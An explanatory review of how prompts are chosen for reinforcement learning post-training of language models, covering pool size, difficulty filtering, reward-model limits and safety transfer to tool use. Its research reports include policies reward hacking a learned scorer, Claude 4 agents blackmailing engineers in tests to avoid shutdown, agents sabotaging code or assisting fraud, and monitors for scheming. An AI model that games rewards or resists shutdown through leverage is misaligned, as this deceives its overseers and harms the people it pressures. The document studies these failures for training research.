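| Imitated answers | Probably not. With identical prompts, the answers largely determined whether later training worked. | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics |
| Preference labels | Unsupported. Varied user prompts did not prevent harm from labels that favoured unsafe responses. | TÜLU 2 13B and Tulu 3 8B, mostly with DPO |
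| Compared responses | Probably not for preferred responses in DPO. It may for rejected ones, whose quality has little effect. Reward models remain largely untested. | Tulu 3 8B; weaker effects in TÜLU 2 13B |
| Reference answers | No, as a general rule. Some models tolerate many errors, but correct answers still give better results. | Qwen and Llama on mathematics; five larger models on database queries |

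## How many prompts does policy training need, and which are worth keeping?

Prompts without answers are easy to collect, but adding more of them can soon stop improving the policy. When Hou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter policy on their pool of more than 200,000 prompts, scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose quickly at first and then improved very little, although the reward kept rising.

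Hou and colleagues followed their runs through one large pool and did not compare pools of different sizes. Further updates on new prompts clearly stopped helping, but the cause could be the reward or the training method as much as the prompts. They suspect both the reward and the training method. With four responses per prompt, a reward model of 32 billion parameters raised the average over five benchmarks from 50.7 to 53.5, while one of 9 billion raised it to 52.3. Using the reward model to pick the best of several responses improved results much more than training the policy against it, so the policy had apparently not learned everything it could from the reward model.

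They recommend as many varied prompts as possible for training the reward model, but only a moderate number of high-quality prompts for the policy. This makes sense because a new labelled prompt gives the reward model more information about which responses are good, while a new unlabelled prompt only gives the policy another chance to earn a reward from a fixed scorer.

### Five million extra prompts

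Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared pools in a larger experiment at ByteDance, described in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters. They started with one million prompts from public sources and human annotators, then collected five million more, mostly from open datasets. (A figure caption gives six million new prompts, perhaps mistakenly using the combined total.) Both collections covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and creative writing.

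Depending on the task, their rewards came either from programs that checked responses directly, for example by running code, or from a generative reward model. This model compared the policy's response with a reference response and gave a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant that the two were equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct answer. For tasks such as creative writing, a conventional reward model chose the best of several responses from the fine-tuned starting model as the reference.

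The five million extra prompts brought no gain. The smaller model scored 37.7 overall after training on either the original million or the enlarged pool. Performance with the enlarged pool peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined.

About 90% of the scores on the new prompts were above 0.5, meaning the policy's responses were scored as better than the references. But when the researchers read the high-scoring responses, many were worse than the references. The policy had learned phrasing that raised its score without improving the response, and this reward hacking was more frequent and severe at higher scores.

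They therefore kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, added them to the original million and trained again from the start. Typical scores differ between subjects, so they normalized scores within each subject before selecting. They also changed the training order, starting with coding prompts, then adding mathematics and finally everything else. The table compares the combined method with ordinary training on the original million.

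| Model and test set | Original million | Selected prompts, code and mathematics first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion parameters, first test set | 37.7 | 38.8 | 1.1 |
| 150 billion parameters, first test set | 49.7 | 50.8 | 1.1 |
| 25 billion parameters, harder test set | 23.9 | 25.1 | 1.2 |
| 150 billion parameters, harder test set | 34.0 | 35.4 | 1.4 |

Human evaluators also preferred the larger model trained this way, scoring it 67.6 against 64.4. Most of the improvement came from selecting prompts. On the harder test set, selection alone raised the larger model's score by 1.1 points, and the new training order added 0.3.

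Results got worse when Shen and colleagues kept more of the new prompts (the lowest-scoring 20% and 50%), and they concluded that high-quality prompts are scarce. The size of the pool itself probably did not cause the decline, though. If training draws prompts at random and stops after a similar number of steps, a larger pool changes the mixture of prompts without lengthening training.

| Share of new prompts kept | New prompts | Their share of the combined pool | Result |
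|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 million | 33% | Best |
| 20% | 1 million | 50% | Worse than 10% |
| 50% | 2.5 million | 71% | Worse than 10% |
| 100% | 5 million | 83% | No better than the original million |

Each row also includes higher-scoring prompts than the row above. The comparison therefore supports selecting low-scoring prompts, but it can't show that half a million is the right number. A random 10% of the new prompts would have been a useful control, because it would have kept the number the same without selecting by score.

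### How long each reward remained useful

The value of further training also depended on the scorer. Shen and colleagues tracked test scores separately for tasks with different kinds of reward:

| Source of reward | How long test scores kept improving |
|---|---|
| Programs that check the response | Throughout training |
| Generative reward model with a known correct answer | Until about step 2,800 |
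| Generative reward model with a reference chosen by another reward model, or a conventional reward model | Until about step 2,100, then declined |

They put code and mathematics first because policies can train on these tasks for a long time without learning to exploit the reward. If open-ended tasks are added later, the policy can reach its best performance on them before reward hacking begins. Chang and colleagues put the reward model stage last in Rufus-Air for much the same reason.

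The researchers also looked at which prompts their selection had removed. For each prompt, they took five responses and counted the edits separating the two most different ones. Without a correct answer to compare with, the generative reward model gave clearly different scores only to responses that differed a lot. For example, it might give very different scores to a bear story and a limerick, but similar scores to two bear stories that differed only in the quality of their endings. Scorers with a correct answer could also distinguish responses that differed by a few words, such as two derivations that diverge at one step.

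The selection had removed creative prompts whose responses differed greatly and mathematics and logic prompts whose responses differed little. Restoring the mathematics and logic prompts improved results slightly further, so the harm seems to have come from the creative prompts. Shen and colleagues think that a policy that learns crude distinctions first loses variety in its responses and then has trouble learning finer distinctions. Their evidence is indirect, since the number of edits is only a rough measure of how responses differ, but the policy's responses to creative prompts did remain more varied after selection than before.

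### Fewer prompts, repeated more often

If training benefits from more steps but not from more prompts, a small pool might be enough. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* examined this with mathematics problems and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For the share of test problems a model gets wrong, L, and the amount of training data, D, the paper fits

log L = −k log D + E,

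where k and E depend on the size of the model. For a model with N billion parameters, k = K/(1 + N₀/N), so larger models learn more from the same data, up to a limit K. One of the fits for pretrained models gives K = 0.135 and N₀ = 11.5. By that fit, ten times as much data would remove about 11% of the errors of a 7-billion-parameter model and 24% of the errors of a 72-billion-parameter one.

In that fit, more data means both more distinct problems and more updates. The paper's experiments with repeated problems separate the two by keeping the total number of draws fixed. With 50,000 draws, for example, 25 repeats would require 2,000 distinct problems, and 100 repeats would require only 500. The smaller sets had the same spread of difficulty as the full set. Results depended mainly on the total number of draws. Repeating problems 25 times did no significant harm, but at 100 repeats the models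 clearly overfit.

These results agree with those of Shen and colleagues, who also found that avoiding repeated prompts did not in itself help. But repetition that is harmless on mathematics problems with reliably checked answers may not be harmless when the reward is learned.

### Training on one problem

The most extreme reduction is to a single prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) filled every batch with 128 copies of one mathematics problem, and the policy wrote eight responses to each copy. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the best single problem raised its average over six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6 to 35.7. Training on all 1,209 problems in the set it came from raised the average to 35.9.

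One of the problems asks for the wind speed at which the pressure on a sail reaches a given value. Before training, the model had trouble only with the final cube root. The stored answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong; the correct value is about 12.7. The model's accuracy on this problem approached 100% within 100 training steps, yet its test scores kept improving for more than 1,000 steps afterwards. Eventually its reasoning on the sail problem became a mix of correct calculation and multilingual gibberish, while its responses to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

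The researchers also trained other models on the sail problem. The last column below gives the gain from this one problem as a share of the gain from all 1,209.

| Model | Before training | One problem | 1,209 problems | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 | 65% |
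| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | 38.2 | 58% |

Training on one problem came close to training on the full set only for the two pretrained mathematics models, partly because these models often failed to put their answers in the format the test expected. Wang and colleagues measured this effect by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the sail problem with a reward for any answer in a readable format, right or wrong. This raised the average score to 29.2 and produced two thirds of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The remaining 5.8 points suggest that rewarding correct answers taught the model something beyond the format, but it didn't need varied prompts to learn the format.

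The choice of problem also mattered. Of 14 problems tried one at a time, 12 raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36% to between 64% and 74%. The weakest of these did no better than the format reward, which reached 65%. The other two reached only 54% and 45% because the model almost never produced the stored answer. One problem had a wrong stored answer, and the other was too hard.

Later work found that models learn from so few prompts only under narrower conditions. Rahman and colleagues found that training on eight prompts did little for Llama-3.2-3B unless it had first learned to imitate step-by-step reasoning. A few prompts can apparently bring out an ability that earlier training has established, but they are a poor substitute for that training. Wu and colleagues found evidence that the training data of Qwen2.5-Math-7B included MATH-500 problems, which is another reason for caution about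 the largest gains.

### Why difficulty matters

Since GRPO learns nothing from a group with identical rewards, a prompt with right-or-wrong scoring is useful only when its group contains both correct and wrong responses. For a pass rate p and a group of G independent responses, all are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

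| Pass rate | 8 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.96 |

With eight responses per prompt, a problem the policy solves 95% of the time wastes about two thirds of its groups, and one it solves 1% of the time wastes more than nine tenths. Larger groups reduce this waste but require more compute.

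The formula may also explain how a single problem can remain useful after the policy has nearly mastered it. At 99% accuracy, a group of eight responses contains both right and wrong ones about 8% of the time. Wang and colleagues used 128 groups per step, so about ten would still have been mixed. An ordinary run that drew the problem only once per pass through the data would rarely get any further signal from it.

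A group of responses with mixed scores doesn't necessarily give a reliable training signal. GRPO usually divides by the spread of scores, which gives a rare success a large advantage. If one of 16 responses succeeds, its advantage is 3.75, compared with 0.97 for a success when half the group succeeds. Chang and colleagues note that the advantage is still 3.75 if the best response scores only 0.1 more than the other 15. Their search agent learned from a language model judge that gave partial credit and scored inconsistently, so a small error in judging could have as much influence as a real solution. When they stopped dividing by the spread, the agent did better at every point where they compared the two versions. Hard prompts are therefore most useful when the reward is accurate.

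### The limits used in Rufus-Air

Difficulty filtering removes prompts that are likely to produce groups of responses that all get the same reward. Chang and colleagues used it before every stage of reinforcement learning in Rufus-Air except the last, where a reward model scores the responses, so there is no pass rate to measure.

| Stage | Too easy | Too hard | Prompts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Pass rate above 80% | Never solved | 121,161 |
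| Coding | Solved in all 4 attempts | No limit for the policy | 29,405 |
| Instruction following | Pass rate above 80% in 8 attempts | No limit for the policy | About 27,000 |
| General agent | Solved reliably | Never solved | About 2,000 |
| Coding agent | Solved reliably | Never solved | About 4,000 |
| Search agent | Solved in 4 or more of 8 attempts | Never solved in 8 attempts | About 2,200 |

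Prompts can also look hard because they are faulty. A policy will never pass a coding problem with a broken test or a mathematics problem with a wrong reference answer. In the reasoning and coding stages, the researchers therefore kept only prompts that a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, could solve at least once. They used another model in the same way for instruction following. The check can't catch every error, and it removes sound problems that the stronger model can't solve.

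The search agent had the strictest limits because a single rollout could involve 100 tool calls. Chang and colleagues started with 36,614 candidate questions and removed about a quarter because the policy could answer them without searching, so they would reward recall instead of research. The policy then attempted each remaining question eight times with its tools. It solved 31.4% of them every time and failed every attempt on 15.5%. Chang and colleagues kept only the questions it solved one, two or three times, which excluded many others that would have produced groups with both correct and incorrect attempts.

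Pass rates estimated from a few attempts are rough. A coding problem with a true pass rate of 95% has a 19% chance of surviving the filter, because the policy may fail one or more of its four attempts. At a true pass rate of 10%, the policy fails all four attempts 66% of the time, which helps explain why the researchers kept coding problems that it had never solved. They also used 64 responses per problem in this stage, enough for even a problem with a 1% pass rate to get both correct and incorrect responses nearly half the time.

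Pass rates change as the policy learns, so a filter applied before training gradually goes out of date. In the reasoning stage, the researchers therefore filtered during training too. They sampled responses to about four times as many prompts as the update needed and kept only the prompts whose responses had an average reward above 0 and no higher than 0.8. As the policy improved, prompts it had never solved began to pass the filter, and prompts it had mastered dropped out.

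Even the filtered pools were sometimes larger than training required. The coding stage used 128 problems per step for 23 steps and then 64 per step. The researchers kept the model from step 33, by which point training had drawn about 3,600 problems, or an eighth of the pool. The search agent trained for 40 steps with 32 questions per step, or 1,280 in total. Such short runs would gain little from millions more prompts unless the new ones were better.

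Chang and colleagues list difficulty filtering among their main findings, but say that some of their conclusions rest on experience rather than full comparisons. Tang and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since their mathematics scores fell when they left out selection by difficulty.

### Predicting difficulty without extra responses

Filtering during training takes a lot of compute because the policy must respond to prompts that the update then ignores. In the usual method, dynamic sampling, the policy keeps responding to new prompts until there is a full batch of mixed groups. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the extra responses with a small model that predicts each prompt's current pass rate.

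Earlier predictors kept a separate record for each prompt, which was empty until training first used the prompt and became outdated as the policy improved. GPS, a method from Qu and colleagues, learns from all the prompts together. After each step, it adds the latest prompts and their rewards to a record of the whole run. A small model condenses this record into a summary of the policy's current ability, then combines the summary with an embedding of each prompt to predict its pass rate. If the policy has recently begun to solve one kind of geometry problem, the predicted pass rates for similar problems can rise before the policy has attempted them.

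GPS then builds the next batch one prompt at a time. It scores each prompt as −(p̂ − 0.5)², where p̂ is the prompt's predicted pass rate. The score is 0 at a pass rate of 50% and −0.16 at 10% or 90%. GPS adds a bonus for prompts whose embeddings are far from those in the current and previous batches, so that it doesn't fill the batch with near-copies of one suitable problem.

The researchers used 40,300 mathematics problems to train two models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks and the total training time.

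| Way of choosing prompts | 1.5 billion parameters | Hours | 7 billion parameters | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9 | 16 | 65.5 | 40 |
| Separate record for each prompt (MoPPS) | 55.4 | 17 | 65.9 | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | 56.5 | 30 | 67.0 | 77 |
| GPS | 56.5 | 16 | 67.4 | 49 |

GPS matched or slightly exceeded dynamic sampling with up to 69% fewer rollouts. With the larger model, GPS took more hours than random choice, mostly because responses were longer. Choosing better prompts added only 1.6 to 1.9 points over random choice in this test, but it added 4.1 to 5.7 points on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

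### Does filtering by difficulty narrow the pool?

A filter can remove whole topics if the policy finds some much easier than others. Take a pool of 600 algebra problems with pass rates around 90% and 400 geometry problems with pass rates around 40%. A filter that drops problems with pass rates above 80% would remove nearly all the algebra. The remaining problems could each be useful, but the policy would receive little reward for maintaining its algebra. Filtering during training carries less of this risk than filtering once beforehand, provided the algebra problems stay in the pool. If the policy got worse at algebra, the pass rates on those problems would fall below 80% and training would use them again.

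The risk also depends on what the filter removes. Discarding uniform groups after sampling loses no information under GRPO. But for the search agent, Chang and colleagues discarded questions that the policy solved in four to seven of eight attempts, which removed prompts it could have learned from. They accepted this to save resource-intensive rollouts.

In the experiments by Qu and colleagues, filtering prompts by difficulty did not harm performance outside mathematics, even without a bonus for variety. On three benchmarks of general knowledge and science, the smaller of the same two models averaged 31.7 after training on random prompts, 32.7 with dynamic sampling, which has no such bonus, and 33.5 with GPS. The larger model averaged 47.1, 49.9 and 51.5. However, the pool contained only mathematics, so the filter had no other subjects to remove.

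When Qu and colleagues removed the variety bonus from GPS, results on Countdown fell substantially. Removing only the comparison with the previous batch lowered them less. This is direct evidence that choosing prompts by predicted difficulty works better with an explicit preference for varied ones. Part of the benefit may come from better predictions, since the predictor gets data from a wider range of prompts. The Countdown prompts are all of one type, so this result doesn't show how much variety of topic or task would matter.

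For a mixed pool, Shen and colleagues normalize scores within each subject so that a subject with generally high scores doesn't disappear from the pool. Their selection still removed some mathematics and logic prompts that turned out to be slightly useful. With a learned reward, a high score may mean that the policy has mastered the prompt or that it has learned to exploit the scorer. Removing the prompt saves computation in the first case and prevents harm in the second, but a developer can't tell from the score alone which prompts to restore later. Shen and colleagues had to read the responses to distinguish the two cases.

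## What happens on prompts that the reward or the training pool does not cover?

Adding prompts to a pool helps only if the reward scores the responses to them accurately. A reward model trained on short chats may give inaccurate scores to summaries of long contracts, in which case adding contracts to the pool trains the policy on those errors. People also use the model in situations that the pool did not cover. For example, a policy trained only on chats may behave differently once it can send emails. How it behaves then depends on how its training on other prompts generalizes.

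### Prompts that the reward model cannot judge

Ivison and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO, using four reward models and three sets of prompts. The reward models had 13 or 70 billion parameters and were trained on either UltraFeedback alone or a mixture of preference datasets that included mathematics. The prompts came from the training set of GSM8K (a benchmark of grade-school math word problems), from math questions in other datasets, or from UltraFeedback.

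Before PPO, the policy solved 46% of GSM8K's test problems. Training on GSM8K prompts with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised this to as much as 62%, although the reward model never checked responses against the known answers. The smaller reward model trained only on UltraFeedback gave worse results with GSM8K prompts, and with mathematics questions from other datasets, than with UltraFeedback's own prompts. Two of the stronger reward models also gave poor results with the questions from other datasets, even though these were closer to the test problems than most UltraFeedback prompts. Ivison and colleagues suggest that weaker reward models generalize poorly to prompts unlike their training prompts.

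They then tried to improve the policy more generally. They found 20,000 mathematics prompts and 20,000 coding prompts, combined them with the UltraFeedback prompts, and drew 60,908 prompts at random from the combined set to match the size of the original pool.

| Reward model | GSM8K, original pool | GSM8K, mixed pool | All benchmarks, original pool | All benchmarks, mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
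| 13 billion parameters, UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 54.5 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13 billion parameters, mixture | 51.0 | 50.5 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70 billion parameters, UltraFeedback | 58.0 | 56.5 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70 billion parameters, mixture | 51.5 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

The overall average fell slightly with every reward model. Ivison and colleagues think UltraFeedback was already varied enough, so the new prompts mainly took training away from other tasks. That can't be the whole explanation, because adding the new prompts without removing any old ones brought no improvement either.

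The mixed pool did much more damage to a policy based on Llama 3 8B. Its average score fell from 65.8 to 58.9, and its reasoning score, which includes GSM8K, fell from 60.8 to 40.6. The researchers do not explain why the policy got so much worse at a skill that the added prompts targeted. A single result isn't enough to tell whether the cause was a misleading reward or an unstable training run.

A smaller experiment kept the type of prompt the same and varied whether the reward model had been trained on the prompts. In *Boosting Deductive Reasoning with Step Signals in RLHF*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on UltraFeedback and a set of computer-generated logic puzzles. They then trained Llama 3 8B either on 6,587 puzzles used to train the reward model or on the same number of mostly new puzzles from the same generator. With the reused puzzles, the policy reached the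 right conclusion on 69.8% of test puzzles, compared with 67.6% with the mostly new ones. It also averaged higher on five outside logic tests (49.1% against 47.8%), although the mostly new puzzles gave better results on three of the five. The researchers suggest that the reward model scored the reused puzzles more accurately, but the differences are small.

Enlarging the set to 20,000 puzzles raised accuracy on the test puzzles to 75.9% but lowered the outside average to 42.3%. The reward model could apparently judge the extra puzzles well enough. The researchers attribute the drop to the policy overfitting to the puzzle format, because puzzles made up a large share of the pool.

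### Why Rufus-Air used the less varied prompts

Chang and colleagues considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts for the last stage of Rufus-Air, which used a reward model with 8 billion parameters. They first used the reward model to score the stored responses in each dataset.

| Source of prompts | Usable records | Mean score, preferred responses | Mean score, rejected responses | Difference |
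|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 |

The negative scores for HH-RLHF don't make it a worse choice, because the overall level of the scores is arbitrary. Judging by the last column, HelpSteer3 looks like the best choice, because the reward model separated its preferred and rejected responses most clearly.

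In training, however, the reward on HelpSteer3 rose slowly, while the policy's scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Chang and colleagues attribute this to HelpSteer3's more varied tasks and more complex instructions, which made it hard for the reward model to score the policy's responses consistently. A clear difference between stored responses evidently did not ensure consistent scoring during training. Responses that one policy writes to the same prompt are probably more alike than the stored pairs, so they are harder to rank.

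Unreliable scores showed up differently here than on ByteDance's added prompts, where the policy received high rewards for poor responses. A developer who watches only for suspiciously high rewards would miss the HelpSteer3 problem.

HH-RLHF worked better, but only after the researchers filtered it. Training on all its prompts had noticeably harmed coding and instruction following, so they removed records with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses. Training on the remaining prompts raised the win rate on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%. It also raised the creative-writing win rate from 38.6% to 53.0%, which was still below the 60.3% of GLM-4.5-Air, the developer's own release of the same base model.

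The researchers also rejected instruction-following and agentic prompts for this stage because the reward model could not reliably judge whether a response met complex constraints. Rufus-Air had already trained on such prompts in earlier stages, with rewards designed for them, so the recipe as a whole still covered a wide range of tasks. Chang and colleagues give no scores for the HelpSteer3 run, and the datasets differ in size and origin as well as variety. Their experience supports checking what a reward model can judge, but doesn't show that less varied prompts are better in themselves.

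### Safety training on chats and behaviour with tools

A policy trained on harmful chat requests learns to refuse in words. When used as an agent, it may still make harmful tool calls, which are structured commands that software carries out.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models and concluded that safety in text does not transfer to tool calls. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (*Behavior Beyond Text*, 2026) used a similar design to measure how often refusals fail to transfer. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, with one chat version and two tool-use versions of each. A program checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or supplying a false approval.

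The five open models they tested refused between 44% and 76% of the chat requests. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary version with tools. Command R had the lowest of these unsafe-call figures, but it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained safety reminders instead of neutral instructions, the share of refusals that failed to carry over fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

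These tests don't isolate the effect of having tools, because the versions with tools also named specific tools in the request. Gupta and colleagues did not train any models, so they can't show that a lack of tool prompts in safety training caused the failures.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested the effect of training more directly. They gave seven open models a tool for retrieving web pages and a set of harmful requests. In a third of the cases where a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal. They then fine-tuned models to refuse the same requests in plain text, without training them on tool calls. Three combinations of model and training recipe made fewer harmful calls while still using the tool for harmless requests, though some harmful calls remained. The researchers ran each recipe only once. Their results suggest that refusal training on chats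 carries over in part to tool calls, more in some models than in others.

Researchers at Anthropic think such a gap contributed to more serious misbehaviour. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models working as agents sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They considered whether some part of training had encouraged the blackmail, but found that reinforcement learning reduced such behaviour. They concluded that the safety training had not covered these situations, so the models fell back on patterns from pretraining, including stories in which an AI behaves badly.

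Their evidence for this is indirect. Better safety data reduced the misbehaviour, but that does not show what originally caused it. Agents also misbehaved in other scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in later tests.

### Experiments with wider safety prompts

Kutasov and colleagues tested a wider range of prompts in reinforcement learning by changing the context of harmful chat requests but not the requests themselves. They added descriptions of tools that were never useful for the request, and made the system prompts longer and more varied. Some system prompts described a situation in which helping with the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable. A model trained on a mixture of the original and altered prompts improved faster on the agent tests than one trained on the original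 prompts alone.

The user requests were identical, so new harmful topics cannot explain the difference. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect substantial in their introduction, but small but significant in their detailed results. They changed the tools and system prompts together, so either could have produced most of the effect.

They also compared fine-tuning datasets for Claude Sonnet 4. Some contained scenarios much like the tests, with an assistant that declined to misbehave. Another contained only chats in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice.

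| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the agent tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, correct actions | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with better ethical reasoning in the responses | About 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice chats produced the same result as training on the largest set of near-test scenarios, with one twenty-eighth of the tokens, and led to better behaviour in a broader assessment. Similarity to the test therefore mattered less than expected, and could even make the test results misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on scenarios like the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained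 on those scenarios.

The quality of the responses mattered far more than the polish of the prompts. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the responses, but only to 2%, a change within the margin of error, when they left out the step in which Claude improved the draft prompts for the advice chats. The model was trained to imitate these responses, as in the earlier fine-tuning experiments. The researchers report similar effects with the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards, but give no figures.

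However, extending a pool to new situations can take it beyond what the reward can judge, and a suitable reward may be hard to find. The researchers also tried selecting responses with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF, but this worked worse than having a language model check that the assistant had not misbehaved. They think the preference model, like Claude itself, was poorly calibrated for such situations.

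*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) also improved behaviour with tools by training only on chats. The researchers gave Qwen 3.6-27B a document describing how it should behave and had it develop 935 scenarios into about 14,000 prompts. The prompts came in pairs that differed in one decisive fact, such as whether someone had given authorization. The model also wrote the grading criteria and graded the responses.

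Reinforcement learning on these prompts lowered the rate of misbehaviour in blackmail, leaking and murder scenarios from 79.1% to 9.0%, and fine-tuning on the model's own best responses lowered it to 3.8%. Each method also lowered the harm score on AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests that require tools, from 22.6 to about 15.

For comparison, the researchers had the model write a similar number of prompts directly from the same list of subjects. Reinforcement learning on these left the misbehaviour rate at 25.1%. The number of prompts and their subjects therefore can't explain the whole gain. But the simpler prompts had no criteria of their own, so the rewards differed too.

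The choice of reward alone had a large effect. When the judge used only the general document, the AgentHarm score rose to 26.7, which was worse than before training. When it used only the criteria for each prompt, the score fell to 16.1, but the model improved little on the blackmail, leaking and murder scenarios. Using both worked better than using either alone.

Training on more varied data is not always enough. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) studies guard models, which detect harmful behaviour in other models. More varied training data consistently helped them detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, but had little or even a negative effect on detecting some other failures. Guard models judge text, as reward models do, so these results may apply more to reward models than to policies.

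### Behaviour that spreads from few prompts

No prompt pool can cover every situation, but some experiments suggest that a policy can learn general habits from a narrow set of prompts.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture with conversations in 12 subject areas, where the reward favored traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. Compared with a model trained on the ordinary mixture with the same compute, the new model did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations and significantly worse on three. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points.

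They then restricted the 5% to conversations about health. The resulting model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, by 11.3 points on average. In one test with programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. In the opposite experiment, they excluded health and science from the added conversations, and the model improved on health evaluations.

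The larger average gain from health prompts doesn't mean that narrow training works better, because the two averages cover different evaluations. The health prompts also resembled those in ordinary training, so the benefit may have come mainly from rewarding different behaviour. Rewarding honesty on health questions seems to teach the model something that also applies to code. Knowledge or skills that only certain prompts require may not transfer in the same way.

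The number of prompts can also be fairly small. In Zhang and colleagues' smallest set, the model wrote at most one pair of prompts for each of the 935 scenarios. Fine-tuning on this set lowered misbehaviour in the agent scenarios from 79.1% to 9.8%. The rate was 1.1% with up to two pairs per scenario and 3.8% with up to eight, so adding prompts soon stopped helping on this test. Every set covered the full range of scenarios, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with only a few of them.

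Earlier training also affects how far behaviour generalizes beyond the training prompts. In Li, Wichers and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), two models had identical alignment fine-tuning but adopted different values, because they had previously trained on documents describing different intended behaviour. A prompt set that generalizes well for one model may therefore generalize less well for another.

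Research on emergent misalignment suggests that similarity to the training prompts matters too. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on one kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, to misbehave on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) uses the original model's activations to measure how far 822 chat prompts lie from the centre of the training prompts. In all 12 settings, the fine-tuned model tended to behave worse on prompts closer to the centre. Good behaviour might spread similarly, but these experiments trained only bad behaviour.

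A model can also behave well on ordinary chats but badly on other prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chats. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure code, 22.3% were misaligned.

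Training on the two datasets in sequence worked much better. After fine-tuning on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chats, the model gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the same system prompt, though this was still about ten times the rate without the system prompt. The chats had removed most of the misbehaviour even on prompts unlike them, but a test with ordinary chat questions would not have detected the rest.

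## What do prompts from users and the web offer, and what limits their use?

Training on prompts that people have already sent to a model is the most direct way to cover the situations in which they will use one. Companies with a chatbot can take these prompts from their product logs. Public comparison sites record the prompts of visitors who compare models. Some people volunteer their conversations, and others write prompts for pay. Developers can also collect questions that people wrote for other people to answer, from forums, textbooks and competition sites.

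### How OpenAI collected prompts for InstructGPT

OpenAI's customers rarely sent GPT-3 the kind of instructions the project needed, so Ouyang and colleagues had contractors write the first prompts instead of taking them from the company's logs. For some prompts, the contractors could choose any task but were asked to vary them. Others were instructions with several worked examples, and the rest were for uses that people had described when they joined the waiting list for OpenAI's models.

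The researchers trained an early version of InstructGPT on contractors' answers and offered it on the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out models. Customers typed instructions there, and OpenAI told them in a recurring notice that it could train on their data. The researchers left out prompts that customers' finished products sent to the models, then applied four rules to the rest.

| Rule | Likely purpose |
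|---|---|
| Remove prompts that share a long opening | Stop one template from filling the pool |
| Keep at most 200 prompts per user | Limit the influence of heavy users |
| Keep each user's prompts together in the training, validation or test set | Avoid testing on near-copies of training prompts |
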